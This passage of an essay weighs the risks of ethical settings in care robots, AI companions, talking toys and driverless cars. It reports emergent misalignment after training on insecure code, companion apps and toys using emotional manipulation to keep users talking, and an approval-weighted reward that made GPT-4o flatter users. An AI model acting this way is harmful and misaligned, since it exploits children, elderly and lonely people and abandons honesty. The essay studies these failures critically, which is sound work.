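None of this evidence directly compares a model that has ethical training with one that lacks it, though Schreiber and Goldstein come closest. Their initially better-aligned models deteriorated more when trained on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60, and the pattern held after they controlled for model size. This is roughly what West and Aydin would predict, but Schreiber and Goldstein caution that the better-aligned models may simply be more sensitive to any further training.

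They also tested DeepSeek-V3.1 alongside its base version, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as an assistant. On a ten-point scale of alignment, the finished model scored 3.74 points lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, averaged over two runs. The gap for the base version was about half as large, at 1.82 points. But with Qwen3-30B, the base version showed emergent misalignment in one of its two runs, and the finished version in neither.

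Someone deciding which robot to put in the woman's flat should care at least as much about how each would behave after tampering as about how far its score would fall. Suppose that tampering takes a finished model from 9 to 5 on the scale and a base model from 6 to 4. The finished model has lost twice as much but still behaves better than the base model.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test this directly by building the companion and the ethical robot from the same parts, with identical memories and identical predictions about people. Independent teams would then try to make each robot harmful, with the same target for both. The target might be to get volunteers, spending the laboratory's money, to buy a useless alarm on at least half of the evenings.

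The teams should have different kinds of access, because the answer may depend on who the culprit is. Some could only talk to the robot, as a user does. Others would get an hour inside its software, like a hacker, and the rest would have the manufacturer's full access and plenty of time. The researchers would record how many hours each team needed, how much the volunteers lost, and whether an inspector running ordinary tests noticed anything wrong.

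An experiment would have to separate the effect of ethics from the effect of how the software is arranged. Each robot, ethical or not, should be tested in one version that chooses every action by a single score and another that spreads its decisions over several parts. Otherwise the ethical robot might look fragile only because its designers had put all its decision-making in one place.

For trained models, the researchers would start with one base model and make two versions that were equally good at conversation and at predicting people. Only one version would have ethical training. They would give both the same harmful training, repeat it several times, and compare how the models behaved at the end and how much their behavior had worsened.

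Built-in ethics would probably have mixed effects on misuse. People who can only talk to the robot should find the ethical one harder to misuse, since it can refuse them. Hackers might find it easier if its rules are stored in one place. The manufacturer would probably need about the same time to misuse either robot, and if so, leaving out the ethics would do almost nothing to protect the woman from the company that built her robot.

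## What manufacturers can gain from unethical settings

A robot that points to the wrong cup earns its maker nothing, so Vanderelst and Winfield expect an unscrupulous manufacturer to choose subtler behavior that brings in money or an advantage over rivals. The maker of the care robot could use the robot to steer what the 82-year-old woman buys, keep her talking, collect information about her, or charge her for company she has come to depend on.

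Even a small change could pay well. Suppose that the fall alarm costs £20 a month and that the robot offers it once to each of 10,000 owners. If 2% would subscribe when asked at 10 a.m. and 8% when asked at 9 p.m., moving the offer to the evening would bring in another 600 subscribers, worth £144,000 a year. These figures are invented, as was the estimate that a programmer could program a companion robot to make the evening sales pitch in 40 hours, at a cost of £4,000.

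If a manufacturer set its home robots to make sales offers when their owners were tired, an inspector who examined one robot would find little wrong with it. The robot might, for example, have told a woman who is afraid of falling about an alarm that works. The pattern would show up only if someone compared the timing of offers across many homes with the times when the owners were tired.

### When selling becomes exploitation

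All shops try to influence their customers, and most do so without exploiting anyone. In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. On his account, the victim can agree to the deal and even gain from it. A driver stuck in a snowdrift may gladly pay ten times the usual price for a tow, and the owner of the tow truck may still have exploited him. So the fact that the alarm makes the woman safer does not justify the evening sales pitch.

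Unfair advantage is harder to define. The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Exploiting a Situation and Exploiting a Person* (1987), suggests that people may usually bargain for their own benefit, but that this is unfair against some people, including those who can't look after themselves in a bargain and those who have stopped bargaining because they trust the other side. A customer in a car showroom knows that the salesman wants her money, but the woman in the flat doesn't expect this from the robot that reminds her about her heart tablet.

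One rough test is whether the customer would still buy if the robot told her why it was making the offer now. She probably would if the reason was "You asked about grab rails this morning", but probably not if it was "You rarely refuse anything after nine". Plenty of ordinary marketing also fails this test, such as sweets beside a supermarket till, so the difference is partly one of degree. But the supermarket puts the sweets in the same place for everyone, while the robot can look for the moment when a particular person is weakest.

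Goodin's account also explains why children, people with dementia and lonely people are the central case. Markets rely on customers to recognise a sales pitch, turn it down, and remember who cheated them. Young children often can't recognise the pitch. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which tested three talking toys, warns that children aged five and under cannot reliably tell an AI from a real person. *AI Toys Advisory* (2025), from the children's advocacy group Fairplay, adds that these children may learn to trust such toys as they trust their caregivers.

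Someone with dementia may recognise an offer perfectly well but forget that she refused it yesterday. If she has a 5% chance of accepting on any one evening, and each evening is a fresh start, the chance that she accepts within 30 evenings is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79.

A customer with a good memory would have lost patience with the offers in the first week and complained to her daughter. A lonely person might remember every offer and still find it hard to refuse, because the robot is her only company that day.

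If the software repeats an offer wherever repetition has worked before, it will end up repeating it mostly to people who have trouble saying no, even if the manufacturer doesn't single them out.

### Steering what people buy

To steer a purchase, a robot needs information about its owner's fears, her budget and when she is likely to give in. A shop assistant can guess at some of this in ten minutes, but a robot can gather it over a year. The owner can also see that the assistant works for the shop, whereas she may not realise that the robot is promoting its manufacturer's products. The robot could also mislead her without lying, for example by describing the manufacturer's alarm accurately and leaving out a cheaper one.

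There is little evidence that products already use advice to sell people things they don't need. Common Sense Media found that some toys marketed as an alternative to screens directed children to apps, videos and subscription content, and some used virtual coins and gems to encourage spending. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites research suggesting that people more readily trust and comply with humanlike machines. But neither source measured whether a machine's advice led to unneeded purchases.

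There is no direct evidence about ethical robots either, since Winfield reported in 2025 that none was in real-world use. Most of what is known about commercial exploitation comes from apps and toys that run on language models, which resemble the companion robot without ethics more than they resemble a robot with an Ethical Layer.

### Keeping people talking

A longer conversation gives a company more chances to show advertisements, sell extras and learn about the user. To prolong a conversation, the software mainly has to detect when the person is about to leave, which people often announce. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of chatbot conversations for phrases such as "goodbye" and found them in 23% of conversations in one set and about 12% in the other two. Conversations with more messages were more likely to include a goodbye.

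They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o model play a user of six popular companion apps. In each test, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a character in the app and then said goodbye. The team collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two team members classified them by hand. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies, or 37.4%, used emotional manipulation. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, never used any. The paper's abstract gives 37% as the rate for all 1,200 goodbyes, but the rate is 31% when Flourish is included.

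About a third of the manipulative replies suggested the user was leaving too soon. Others said the character would be hurt, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. Some described the character physically restraining the user, for example by grabbing the user's arm.

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a friendly farewell sent 0.23 further messages on average. Those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60, more than 15 times as many. (The paper reports up to 14 times more because it counts only the increase.) They also stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. The extra 82 seconds is a small gain, but an app could use the same tactic every night.

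Jessie's users stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, whereas television viewers mostly enjoy finding out how a cliffhanger ends. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the teasing line raised ratings of curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 but left enjoyment almost unchanged. The team also read 250 conversations from the first experiment in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the person said again that she wanted to leave. Many were polite, and one reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

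The teasing line worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. This counts against the argument that ethical robots are dangerous because they will understand people so well. Jessie used a fixed sentence and needed to know only that the person was leaving. A robot that knew which secret the person most wanted to hear might do better, but the experiments did not test that.

They also tested what the company might lose. Another 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. A neutral farewell scored 46 out of 100 and the teasing line 43, not a significant difference. "I exist solely for you, remember?", followed by a plea not to leave, scored 70, and grabbing the user's arm scored 74. So the tactic that kept people longest also seemed to annoy them least. Vanderelst and Winfield are probably right that a sensible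 manufacturer would be subtle.

This evidence all concerns text on a screen, and the participants were paid volunteers with an average age in the forties. People might find a physical robot in their home harder to leave than Jessie, or easier to ignore.

Tests of toys come closer to the care robot, because some of the toys are small robots. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys on behalf of the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, but could fully test only three. Two sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn complained at a US Senate hearing in January 2026 that the Miko robot told children "please don't go!" and "take me with you". When Common Sense Media's testers, using an account for a six-year-old, ignored a toy called Bondu, it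 sent several messages to get their attention back. These are useful warnings, but the testers were adults posing as children, so the tests don't show how often real children hear such things or how much longer they play as a result.

### Collecting personal data

Companies have long collected information about their customers. A supermarket loyalty card records what a customer buys when she hands it over at the till. A care robot could also collect what its owner says when she thinks she is talking to a friend. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which people disclosed more to humanlike machines. A manufacturer that knew which questions made an owner open up could encourage her to disclose more. Common Sense Media reports that when a tester told a toy called Grem that she felt she could trust it with her thoughts, the toy replied that it would always be available.

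Some toys listen much more than others. Murray and colleagues found one that records only while the child holds down a button and another that keeps recording for ten seconds after the child stops speaking. They discovered that a third listens all the time when it joined in a nearby conversation. PIRG repeated the exercise with seven toys in 2026, and Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them listened whenever they were on. One, a robotic pet from Ropet, also took photographs of a researcher unexpectedly, even in a mode that the company says prevents new photographs.

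The toys that Common Sense Media examined collect recordings, transcripts, and data on the child's emotional tone and on what makes the child engage or lose interest. A company that wanted to keep children playing would find the data on engagement especially useful. Miko's maker also says in a notice that it may share some data with game developers and advertising partners (The National, 2025). In a poll that Common Sense Media published in January 2026, 42% of parents wanted AI toys to save no data.

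A talking toy has to process a child's voice to answer, so recording it isn't exploitation in itself. The tests show that toys collect a lot of data, but not that a manufacturer used a particular child's secrets to make money or designed its toy to coax them out. For the care robot, it might be reasonable to draw the line at using information for a purpose other than the one the woman gave it for. The robot needs to know that she felt dizzy in the bath to suggest a rubber mat, but an advertising partner doesn't need to know that.

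### Charging for company

A manufacturer can sell a companion robot cheaply, let the owner grow attached to it, and then raise the price of keeping it. She can't easily switch to a rival, since a new robot would remember nothing about her. To set the price well, the manufacturer needs to know how attached she is and how much she can pay.

De Freitas and colleagues mention that when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reported reactions like grief. The episode suggests that a company could charge some of its customers a lot not to change the character they know, though Replika itself made no such demand.

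Toy companies already use most elements of this business model. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that Miko's maker markets it as "Built to be your new best friend". Murray and colleagues list the Miko 3 robot at $199, with an optional $14.99 monthly subscription for extra games, videos and branded content. Alilo's subscription pays for the conversation itself, with the chatbot in its talking bunny costing $4.99 a month, according to Daily Voice. The company markets the toy for children as young as three.

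Common Sense Media objects most strongly to toys that present themselves as constant companions but limit free use to 30 hours a month. It says that a child who has grown attached may be distressed when the time runs out, or when her family can't afford to renew. The limit would also give the maker a reason to prolong conversations. Suppose a child talks to her toy for 50 minutes a day, or 25 hours in a 30-day month. If the toy adds 15 minutes a day by calling her back whenever she wanders off, she reaches 32.5 hours, and her parents have to pay or explain to her why the toy has stopped talking.

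A monthly fee can be fair, because running a language model costs money every time someone speaks to it. Many lonely people also benefit from the product. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work by some of the same researchers in which AI companions reduced loneliness. But it is unfair to make someone more dependent on the product in order to charge them for it. In the same poll, only 22% of parents wanted an AI toy to be a companion for their child, and 56% explicitly did not.

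### Deliberate, tolerated and unnoticed harm

A product can harm its users even if nobody decided that it should. The harm is deliberate if someone at the company chooses a setting because it will make money at the users' expense. It is tolerated if the company learns of the harm and doesn't fix it, perhaps because the behaviour is profitable or would be expensive to change. It is unnoticed if nobody at the company knows about it, which can easily happen when engineers train a system to maximise something that only roughly matches what is good for people.

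In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it completely on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. In one stage of training, the company scores a model's answers on several measures and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main measure, which had been limiting flattery.

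Suppose that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main measure and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main measure has the rest, the flattering answer wins when

0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w*,

which means when *w* is above 0.375. With a weight of 0.3 the model learns to be honest, and with 0.4 it learns to flatter. The scores are invented, but they show how a model can start to flatter people although nobody has typed in anything like the minus sign from the shell game.

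OpenAI doesn't appear to have wanted the model to flatter users. Its published rules for the model discourage flattery, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025). Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, and it released the update because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If it had kept the update after that weekend, it would have been tolerating the harm.

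A well-meaning maker of care robots could repeat the mistake by putting a green button on the robot's chest and asking owners to press it after a pleasant conversation. A robot that agreed a dizzy spell was nothing to worry about might well get more presses than one that suggested ringing the doctor.

The companion apps are harder to grade. De Freitas and colleagues think companies have a motive to manipulate users, because engagement brings in money, but they leave open whether designers know how common the manipulation is. It could come from the developers' instructions or from training. On Character.ai, which advertised millions of user-created characters, some of the manipulation may have come from users who wrote clingy characters for fun. The results also fit the motive imperfectly, since PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, but Chai had the lowest rate of the five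 apps. A company that has read the study, though, can no longer claim to be unaware of the problem.

Common Sense Media judges that the makers deliberately built emotional bonding into the toys to increase engagement. This seems right about the slogans and the monthly limits, since a company has to choose to set a 30-hour cap. It is less clear for a remark like "please don't go!", because the testers didn't see the companies' internal decisions and the language model that runs the toy might have produced the remark without the company intending it.

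As Alilo's bunny shows, it can be hard to tell whether a company is tolerating a harm or has tried and failed to fix it. After PIRG's tests in 2025, the company said it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". A year later the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers, according to Daily Voice, and PIRG called whatever fix the company had made insufficient. Perhaps the engineers tried and failed, or perhaps the company didn't want to pay for a better filter. Another company had managed a repair. Its teddy bear, which had failed badly in 2025, cut such conversations off in the later tests, even in longer chats.

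An explicit ethical rule could help most with harm that nobody has noticed. If the care robot's Ethical Layer rejected any action meant to delay someone who had said goodnight, it could overrule habits the robot picked up in training. Its log would also show the engineers how often this happened. There are other ways to prevent such harm. Flourish, which also runs on a language model, gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes. And if the company wants the woman to stay up talking, it can write a rule that lets the robot ask her to.

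## Who should be able to change a robot's ethics settings?

If a care robot has a rule that lets it ask its owner to stay up talking, someone was able to set that rule. The power to change a robot's ethics settings might belong to its users, its manufacturer, the state, or, once the robot is sold, nobody. In the 82-year-old woman's case, each arrangement would prevent some abuses and allow others.

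| Who can change the settings | Abuse it prevents | Abuse it permits |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The company putting sales ahead of her, if the menu has an option to stop that | Her son making the robot slower to report a fall |
| The manufacturer | Tampering by relatives and technicians | The evening sales pitch |
| The state | The sales pitch and the son's tampering, if inspectors can enforce the rules | An official who wants fewer ambulance calls changing the threshold in every home |
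| Nobody after the sale | Later tampering by anyone, including the company | Anything the company built in beforehand |

Hard-coding the ethics, as Vanderelst and Winfield advise, would stop anyone else from changing the manufacturer's choices. If the robot arrived with the evening sales pitch built in, neither the woman nor a technician who felt sorry for her could turn it off. If nobody at all could change the settings, nobody could correct a robot that failed to report falls either. A company that sends its products software updates will probably want to keep the power to change the settings, so in practice the manufacturer may well be the only one who can.

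### The ethical knob

Most of the debate about adjustable ethics concerns driverless cars, where a setting could determine who dies in a crash. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes giving the passenger a dial. In altruistic mode the car protects people outside it, in egoistic mode it protects its passengers, and in impartial mode it gives everyone equal weight. A parent might turn the dial towards egoism when a child is on board.

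A finer version of the knob has a position *x* between 0 and 1, which gives the passenger's life a weight of *x* and anyone else's a weight of 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each person's chance of dying by that weight and chooses the action with the lower score. Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and driving on has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. With *x* at 0.6, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and driving on scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 70%, driving on would score only 0.28, so the car would drive on, although an impartial car would still swerve.

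The car swerves only if the pedestrian's risk is more than *x*/(1 − *x*) times the passenger's. That ratio is 1.5 when *x* is 0.6 and 99 when *x* is 0.99. At the higher setting, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 2% risk.

The argument for the knob is partly legal. Drivers who save themselves by harming someone else can often plead necessity, because their own lives were in danger. A programmer who makes the same choice is in no danger, and Contissa and colleagues doubt that any legal system would excuse a programmer for making a car kill several people to save one. The defence might cover a passenger who sets the knob, because she knows that her own life may be at stake. Contissa and colleagues also expect people to accept driverless cars more readily if they can choose the ethics settings.

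This stretches the idea of necessity a long way, because someone setting a knob in her driveway has time to think, unlike a driver reacting to an emergency. Contissa and colleagues recognize some of this difficulty. They doubt that necessity would excuse a passenger who avoided a 2% risk by killing someone, and they want regulators or courts to limit how selfish a setting can be. Within that limit, they expect selfish passengers to pay more for insurance.

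The knob would also benefit manufacturers, because it moves much of the liability to the passenger. Contissa and colleagues see this as an advantage because it could help bring the cars to market, though they would hold the manufacturer liable if the knob offered an illegal setting. But the manufacturer still chooses the knob's default setting, range and labels. If most passengers never changed the default, the manufacturer would in effect have chosen the ethics, while passengers bore much of the liability.

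Another weakness of the knob as a protection against exploitation is that it adjusts only the balance between passengers and pedestrians, not the weight given to the manufacturer's profits. An equivalent dial on the care robot would adjust the balance between the woman's savings and the company's revenue. Hardly any customer would turn it towards the company, so a company that wanted to exploit her would leave out that dial and offer other settings, such as the robot's voice.

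### A care robot that a care home can tune

Rajitha Ramanayake and Vivek Nallur designed the robot in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* for buyers with different ideas of good care. Rewriting a robot's rules for each place takes a lot of work. They cite an estimate that adapting one driverless car design to local ethics would take nearly 200 rules. Their robot instead has adjustable values for the resident's autonomy, her wellbeing and how much risk the robot takes.

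The robot comes with two rules. It must obey the resident, and it must tell a care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take her medicine. The robot may break a rule only if doing so fits its values and the stored judgements of an experienced care practitioner support doing so.

Ramanayake and Nallur simulated four versions of the robot in six cases. The medicine was a painkiller, a blood pressure drug or insulin, and the resident had previously missed either zero or two doses. In every case she acknowledged the reminders but never took the medicine.

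In three of the cases, tuning made no difference. All four robots alerted a care worker at the first broken promise if the medicine was insulin, or if it was the blood pressure drug and she had already missed two doses. They differed most over the painkiller. When she had missed no earlier doses, a robot that valued autonomy but avoided risk kept reminding her. The two robots more willing to take risks eventually recorded the missed dose and left her alone, and the robot that put wellbeing first called a care worker after she had broken her promise twice.

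Two ethicists rated each robot in each case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Of their 48 ratings, 47 were 3 or higher, and the average was 4.1. The exception was a 2 for a robot that kept asking the resident to take a painkiller after two missed doses. The same ethicist gave a 3 to a robot with different values that did the same thing.

The ratings are hard to interpret because Ramanayake and Nallur asked the ethicists to take each robot's character into account. One ethicist gave only 3s to two robots that prioritized the resident's autonomy but reported the missed blood pressure drug. The ethicist thought robots with such extreme values should have left the resident alone, even against expert opinion. So the ratings partly measure whether a robot acted in character, which a robot tuned to sell fall alarms could also do, and are less useful for judging whether anyone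 should have chosen that character.

It also matters who tunes the robot. In Ramanayake and Nallur's examples, the care home does, while the resident lives with the result. A short-staffed home might prefer a robot that rarely calls staff. The practitioner's judgements would limit this when the medicine was important, but the home can edit those judgements too. Giving the choice to "the user" protects the resident only if she is the user, or if someone with her interests at heart chooses for her.

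### A selfish setting as a prisoner's dilemma

The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that the state should impose one setting on every driverless car. Their rule, as quoted in Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, is "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" They think that owners who could choose their own settings would end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off.

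Suppose that a selfish setting cuts its owner's risk by 1 unit and raises the risk to others by 3. If Ann and Ben own the only two cars on the road, Ann's risk changes as follows:

| | Ben's car is impartial | Ben's car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's car is impartial** | 0 | +3 |
| **Ann's car is selfish** | −1 | +2 |

Ann is 1 unit safer if she chooses the selfish setting, whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. If both choose it, each gains 1 unit from their own choice and loses 3 from the other's, so both end up 2 units worse off than if neither had chosen it.

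Suppose there are many cars, a share *s* of the other owners are selfish, and the harm spreads evenly. An impartial owner then faces 3*s* units of extra risk, and a selfish owner faces 3*s* − 1. Once more than a third of owners are selfish, even the selfish owners are in more danger than if everyone had stayed impartial. But any of them who switched back would add 1 unit to their own risk. Gogoll and Müller expect people who start out willing to sacrifice themselves to notice that others are taking advantage of them and switch to selfish settings too.

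The direction of the result doesn't depend on the invented numbers 1 and 3. If the car predicts crashes correctly, an impartial setting minimises expected deaths, so any setting that protects the owner more must add at least as much risk for others as it removes for the owner. In the knob example, the car spared its passenger a 50% risk by exposing a pedestrian to a 70% risk. People who walk everywhere have even more reason to want a mandatory setting, since they bear the extra risk and never get the benefit.

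This argument applies to the care robot only where its settings affect other people. If the woman wants two pill reminders instead of three, nobody else is in more danger, so the state has little reason to choose the number for her. But a landlord who set the robot to ignore the smoke alarm in her kitchen would put the neighbours at risk, so a common rule makes sense there.

A mandatory setting also depends on the state using its power well. Bracanović imagines a later version that considers people's age, health, profession and criminal record when deciding whom to save. He also argues that even a rule based only on the number of lives saved would frighten people, much as patients would fear a hospital that killed healthy visitors to give their organs to five others. That comparison seems too strong, because people already accept a risk of dying on the road, and a mandatory setting would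 reduce it. But his worry about profiling is reasonable, because a government that controls every car's settings can later add these criteria.

### What buyers say they want

A mandatory setting saves lives only if people buy the cars. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of US residents. In one, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell to 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

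Participants were less keen to own such a car. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised deaths was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers. They didn't want the government to decide either. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one legally required to minimise deaths.

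Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that a mandatory setting could increase deaths by putting people off a safer technology. To see how easily this could happen, suppose that human drivers would kill 1,000 people a year, and that replacing them all with driverless cars would prevent 900 of those deaths with an impartial setting or 850 with a selfish one. If 60% of cars were driverless and selfish, they would prevent 0.6 × 850 = 510 deaths. To prevent as many, impartial cars would have to make up about 57% of all cars (510/900). With these invented figures, requiring the impartial setting would increase deaths if it put off more than about one buyer in 18.

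The surveys can't show how many buyers a law would put off. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions that answers to such questions may not reflect the real situation. Participants earned 25 cents for judging crashes whose outcomes were certain, involving cars that almost none of them had ridden in. Bonnefon and colleagues say that opinion this early might not last. Car buyers may think much more about price, and may never learn what the setting is.

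Later experiments support the finding that people's views depend on where they imagine themselves. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, asked people to judge as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Participants tended to protect themselves, though less so as the number of lives at stake rose. A further experiment found no sign that people were giving answers to make themselves look good. But the conflict between approving of a car and buying it may be partly due to how the questions were asked. When psychologists had people consider a crash as both passenger and pedestrian, the inconsistency disappeared. Ann and Ben are in roughly that position, since each is sometimes in the other's path.

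Manufacturers have to sell to these buyers. In October 2016 the magazine *Car and Driver* quoted Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, as saying that its driverless cars would save the people inside, because those were the people the cars could be most certain of saving. After public criticism, the parent company, Daimler, said that the magazine had misquoted him and that neither programmers nor automated systems had the right to weigh human lives against each other. Daimler didn't say how its cars would treat pedestrians. If the quotation was accurate, it fits Contissa and colleagues' expectation that manufacturers who choose the settings will favor passengers, because passengers buy or rent the cars.

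### Cars that don't choose between lives

Daimler's clarification resembles Bracanović's proposal that cars should have no rules for choosing one life over another. He admits that a mandatory setting would save more lives but thinks it wrong for the state to use some people merely as a means of saving others. A German government ethics commission took a similar view in 2017, saying that "human lives must not be 'offset' against each other". Germany passed a law on autonomous driving in 2021, and *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) refers to its "(non-)regulation" of such dilemmas.

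Leaving out these rules would not make a car neutral, as an example from Bonnefon and colleagues shows. Two companies sell cars that each eliminate 80% of road deaths, so either company's cars would reduce 1,000 deaths to 200. With the first company's cars, those deaths would be split equally between 100 passengers and 100 pedestrians. The second company's cars favour passengers, so 20 passengers and 180 pedestrians would die. Customers would flock to the second company.

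Bracanović quotes this example and discusses it as though ethics settings could eliminate the remaining 20% of deaths. But in the example, the same number of people die with either company's cars, and the only difference is who dies. A company could produce that difference without any rule about whom to sacrifice, for instance by having its cars drive a little closer to cyclists to keep away from lorries, or brake slightly later at crossings. Somebody has to choose those distances, and a ban on weighing lives in a crash would leave the choice with the manufacturer.

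### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, steers and brakes while a person supervises, and it already lets drivers choose a more or less aggressive profile. In 2022 Tesla had to remove a function that let cars roll through stop signs. According to The Drive, whether a car did this depended on the profile the driver chose, and both "Average" and "Assertive" allowed it.

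NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US road safety regulator, explains how the function worked. A car could drive at up to 5.6 mph through a junction where every road had a stop sign. The driver had to have enabled the function, visibility had to be good, no road could have a speed limit above 30 mph, and the car had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.

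This is a mild version of the knob's egoistic mode, which saves the driver a few seconds at some risk to anyone the cameras have missed. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from it and that the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, said "there were no safety issues". Even so, Tesla had offered drivers an option that traffic law forbids, and no one else could have offered it, though the final choice was the driver's.

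Tesla introduced rolling stops through a software update in October 2020. It met the regulator twice in January 2022, decided on a recall the day after the second meeting, and disabled the function on 53,822 cars through another update. If nobody could have changed the software after the sale, Tesla could not have added the function to cars that people already owned or removed it this way.

In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the software because it could misbehave at junctions and did not always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023). In October 2025 Tesla released a profile called "Mad Max", with "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing "Hurry" profile, according to release notes quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. Some drivers said on social media that it could exceed the speed limit.

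The regulator asked Tesla for information about the mode but added that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible", according to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025). Contissa and colleagues would go further and hold a manufacturer liable for offering an illegal setting. If the driver alone is responsible, a company can sell aggressive driving as a feature and leave its customers to pay the fines.

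The regulator was already investigating the software more broadly. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) records an inquiry that began on 7 October 2025, shortly before drivers received Mad Max, and covers about 2.9 million cars. *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe* (Jain, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Tesla had obtained five more weeks to review over 8,000 possible violations. That count includes all driving profiles, so it doesn't show how much the aggressive settings contribute.

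In October 2026 the regulator also began considering a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, which it estimates number 1,000. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes the allegation, which rests on three links to video footage. If the petition is right, it will be hard to blame the user, because a passenger in a robotaxi isn't driving.

In the rolling-stop case, drivers chose from a menu, the regulator objected to one option, and the manufacturer removed it from every car. A similar division of powers could suit the care robot. The woman would decide how often it reminds her and when it may ring her daughter, a public rule would forbid settings that favour the company's sales, and the company could still repair mistakes. But breaches of that rule would be harder to notice than a car rolling through a stop sign, which anyone at the junction can see. The woman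 can't tell from inside her flat that the robot makes its offers at the hour when she is least likely to refuse.

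## Does the fear of being found out restrain manufacturers?

If the woman never learns why her robot makes its offers in the evening, she can't punish the company. The company then has to worry only that somebody else will find out and tell people. Vanderelst and Winfield rely heavily on this worry to keep manufacturers honest, but they offer no evidence that it works, and their own example, Volkswagen, cheated anyway.

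### When cheating pays

Their claim is easier to test as a calculation. A company that cares only about money has a reason not to exploit its customers if

p × L > G,

where G is what it gains from the abuse, L is what it loses if people find out, and p is the chance that they do. Suppose that a company would gain €100 million and lose €1 billion. The threat of exposure should deter it if the chance of exposure is above 10%.

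Exposure usually takes time, and a distant loss matters less to a company than an immediate one. If a €1 billion loss comes five years after the gain and the company discounts the future at 10% a year, the loss is worth €1 billion / 1.1⁵ = €621 million today. The chance of exposure then has to be above 100/621, or about 16%, for the expected loss to exceed a €100 million gain.

A company also can't lose more than it has. If it has paid out its gains to shareholders and owns only €300 million, it can go bankrupt and leave the rest of the €1 billion unpaid. To deter it, the chance of exposure would have to be above 33%, or about 54% with the five-year delay. So a start-up that makes care robots has less to fear than a large carmaker.

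A manufacturer that is found out can face legal penalties, such as fines and compensation, and can lose business if customers stop buying its products or will only buy them at a discount. Vanderelst and Winfield's claim about reputation is mainly about lost business. A government can raise weak penalties, but it can't make customers care about what the manufacturer did.

### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

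In 2006, Volkswagen began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American pollution limits. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the people in charge realised they could not meet the limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, with a car that enough Americans would want. They decided to cheat on the emissions test instead.

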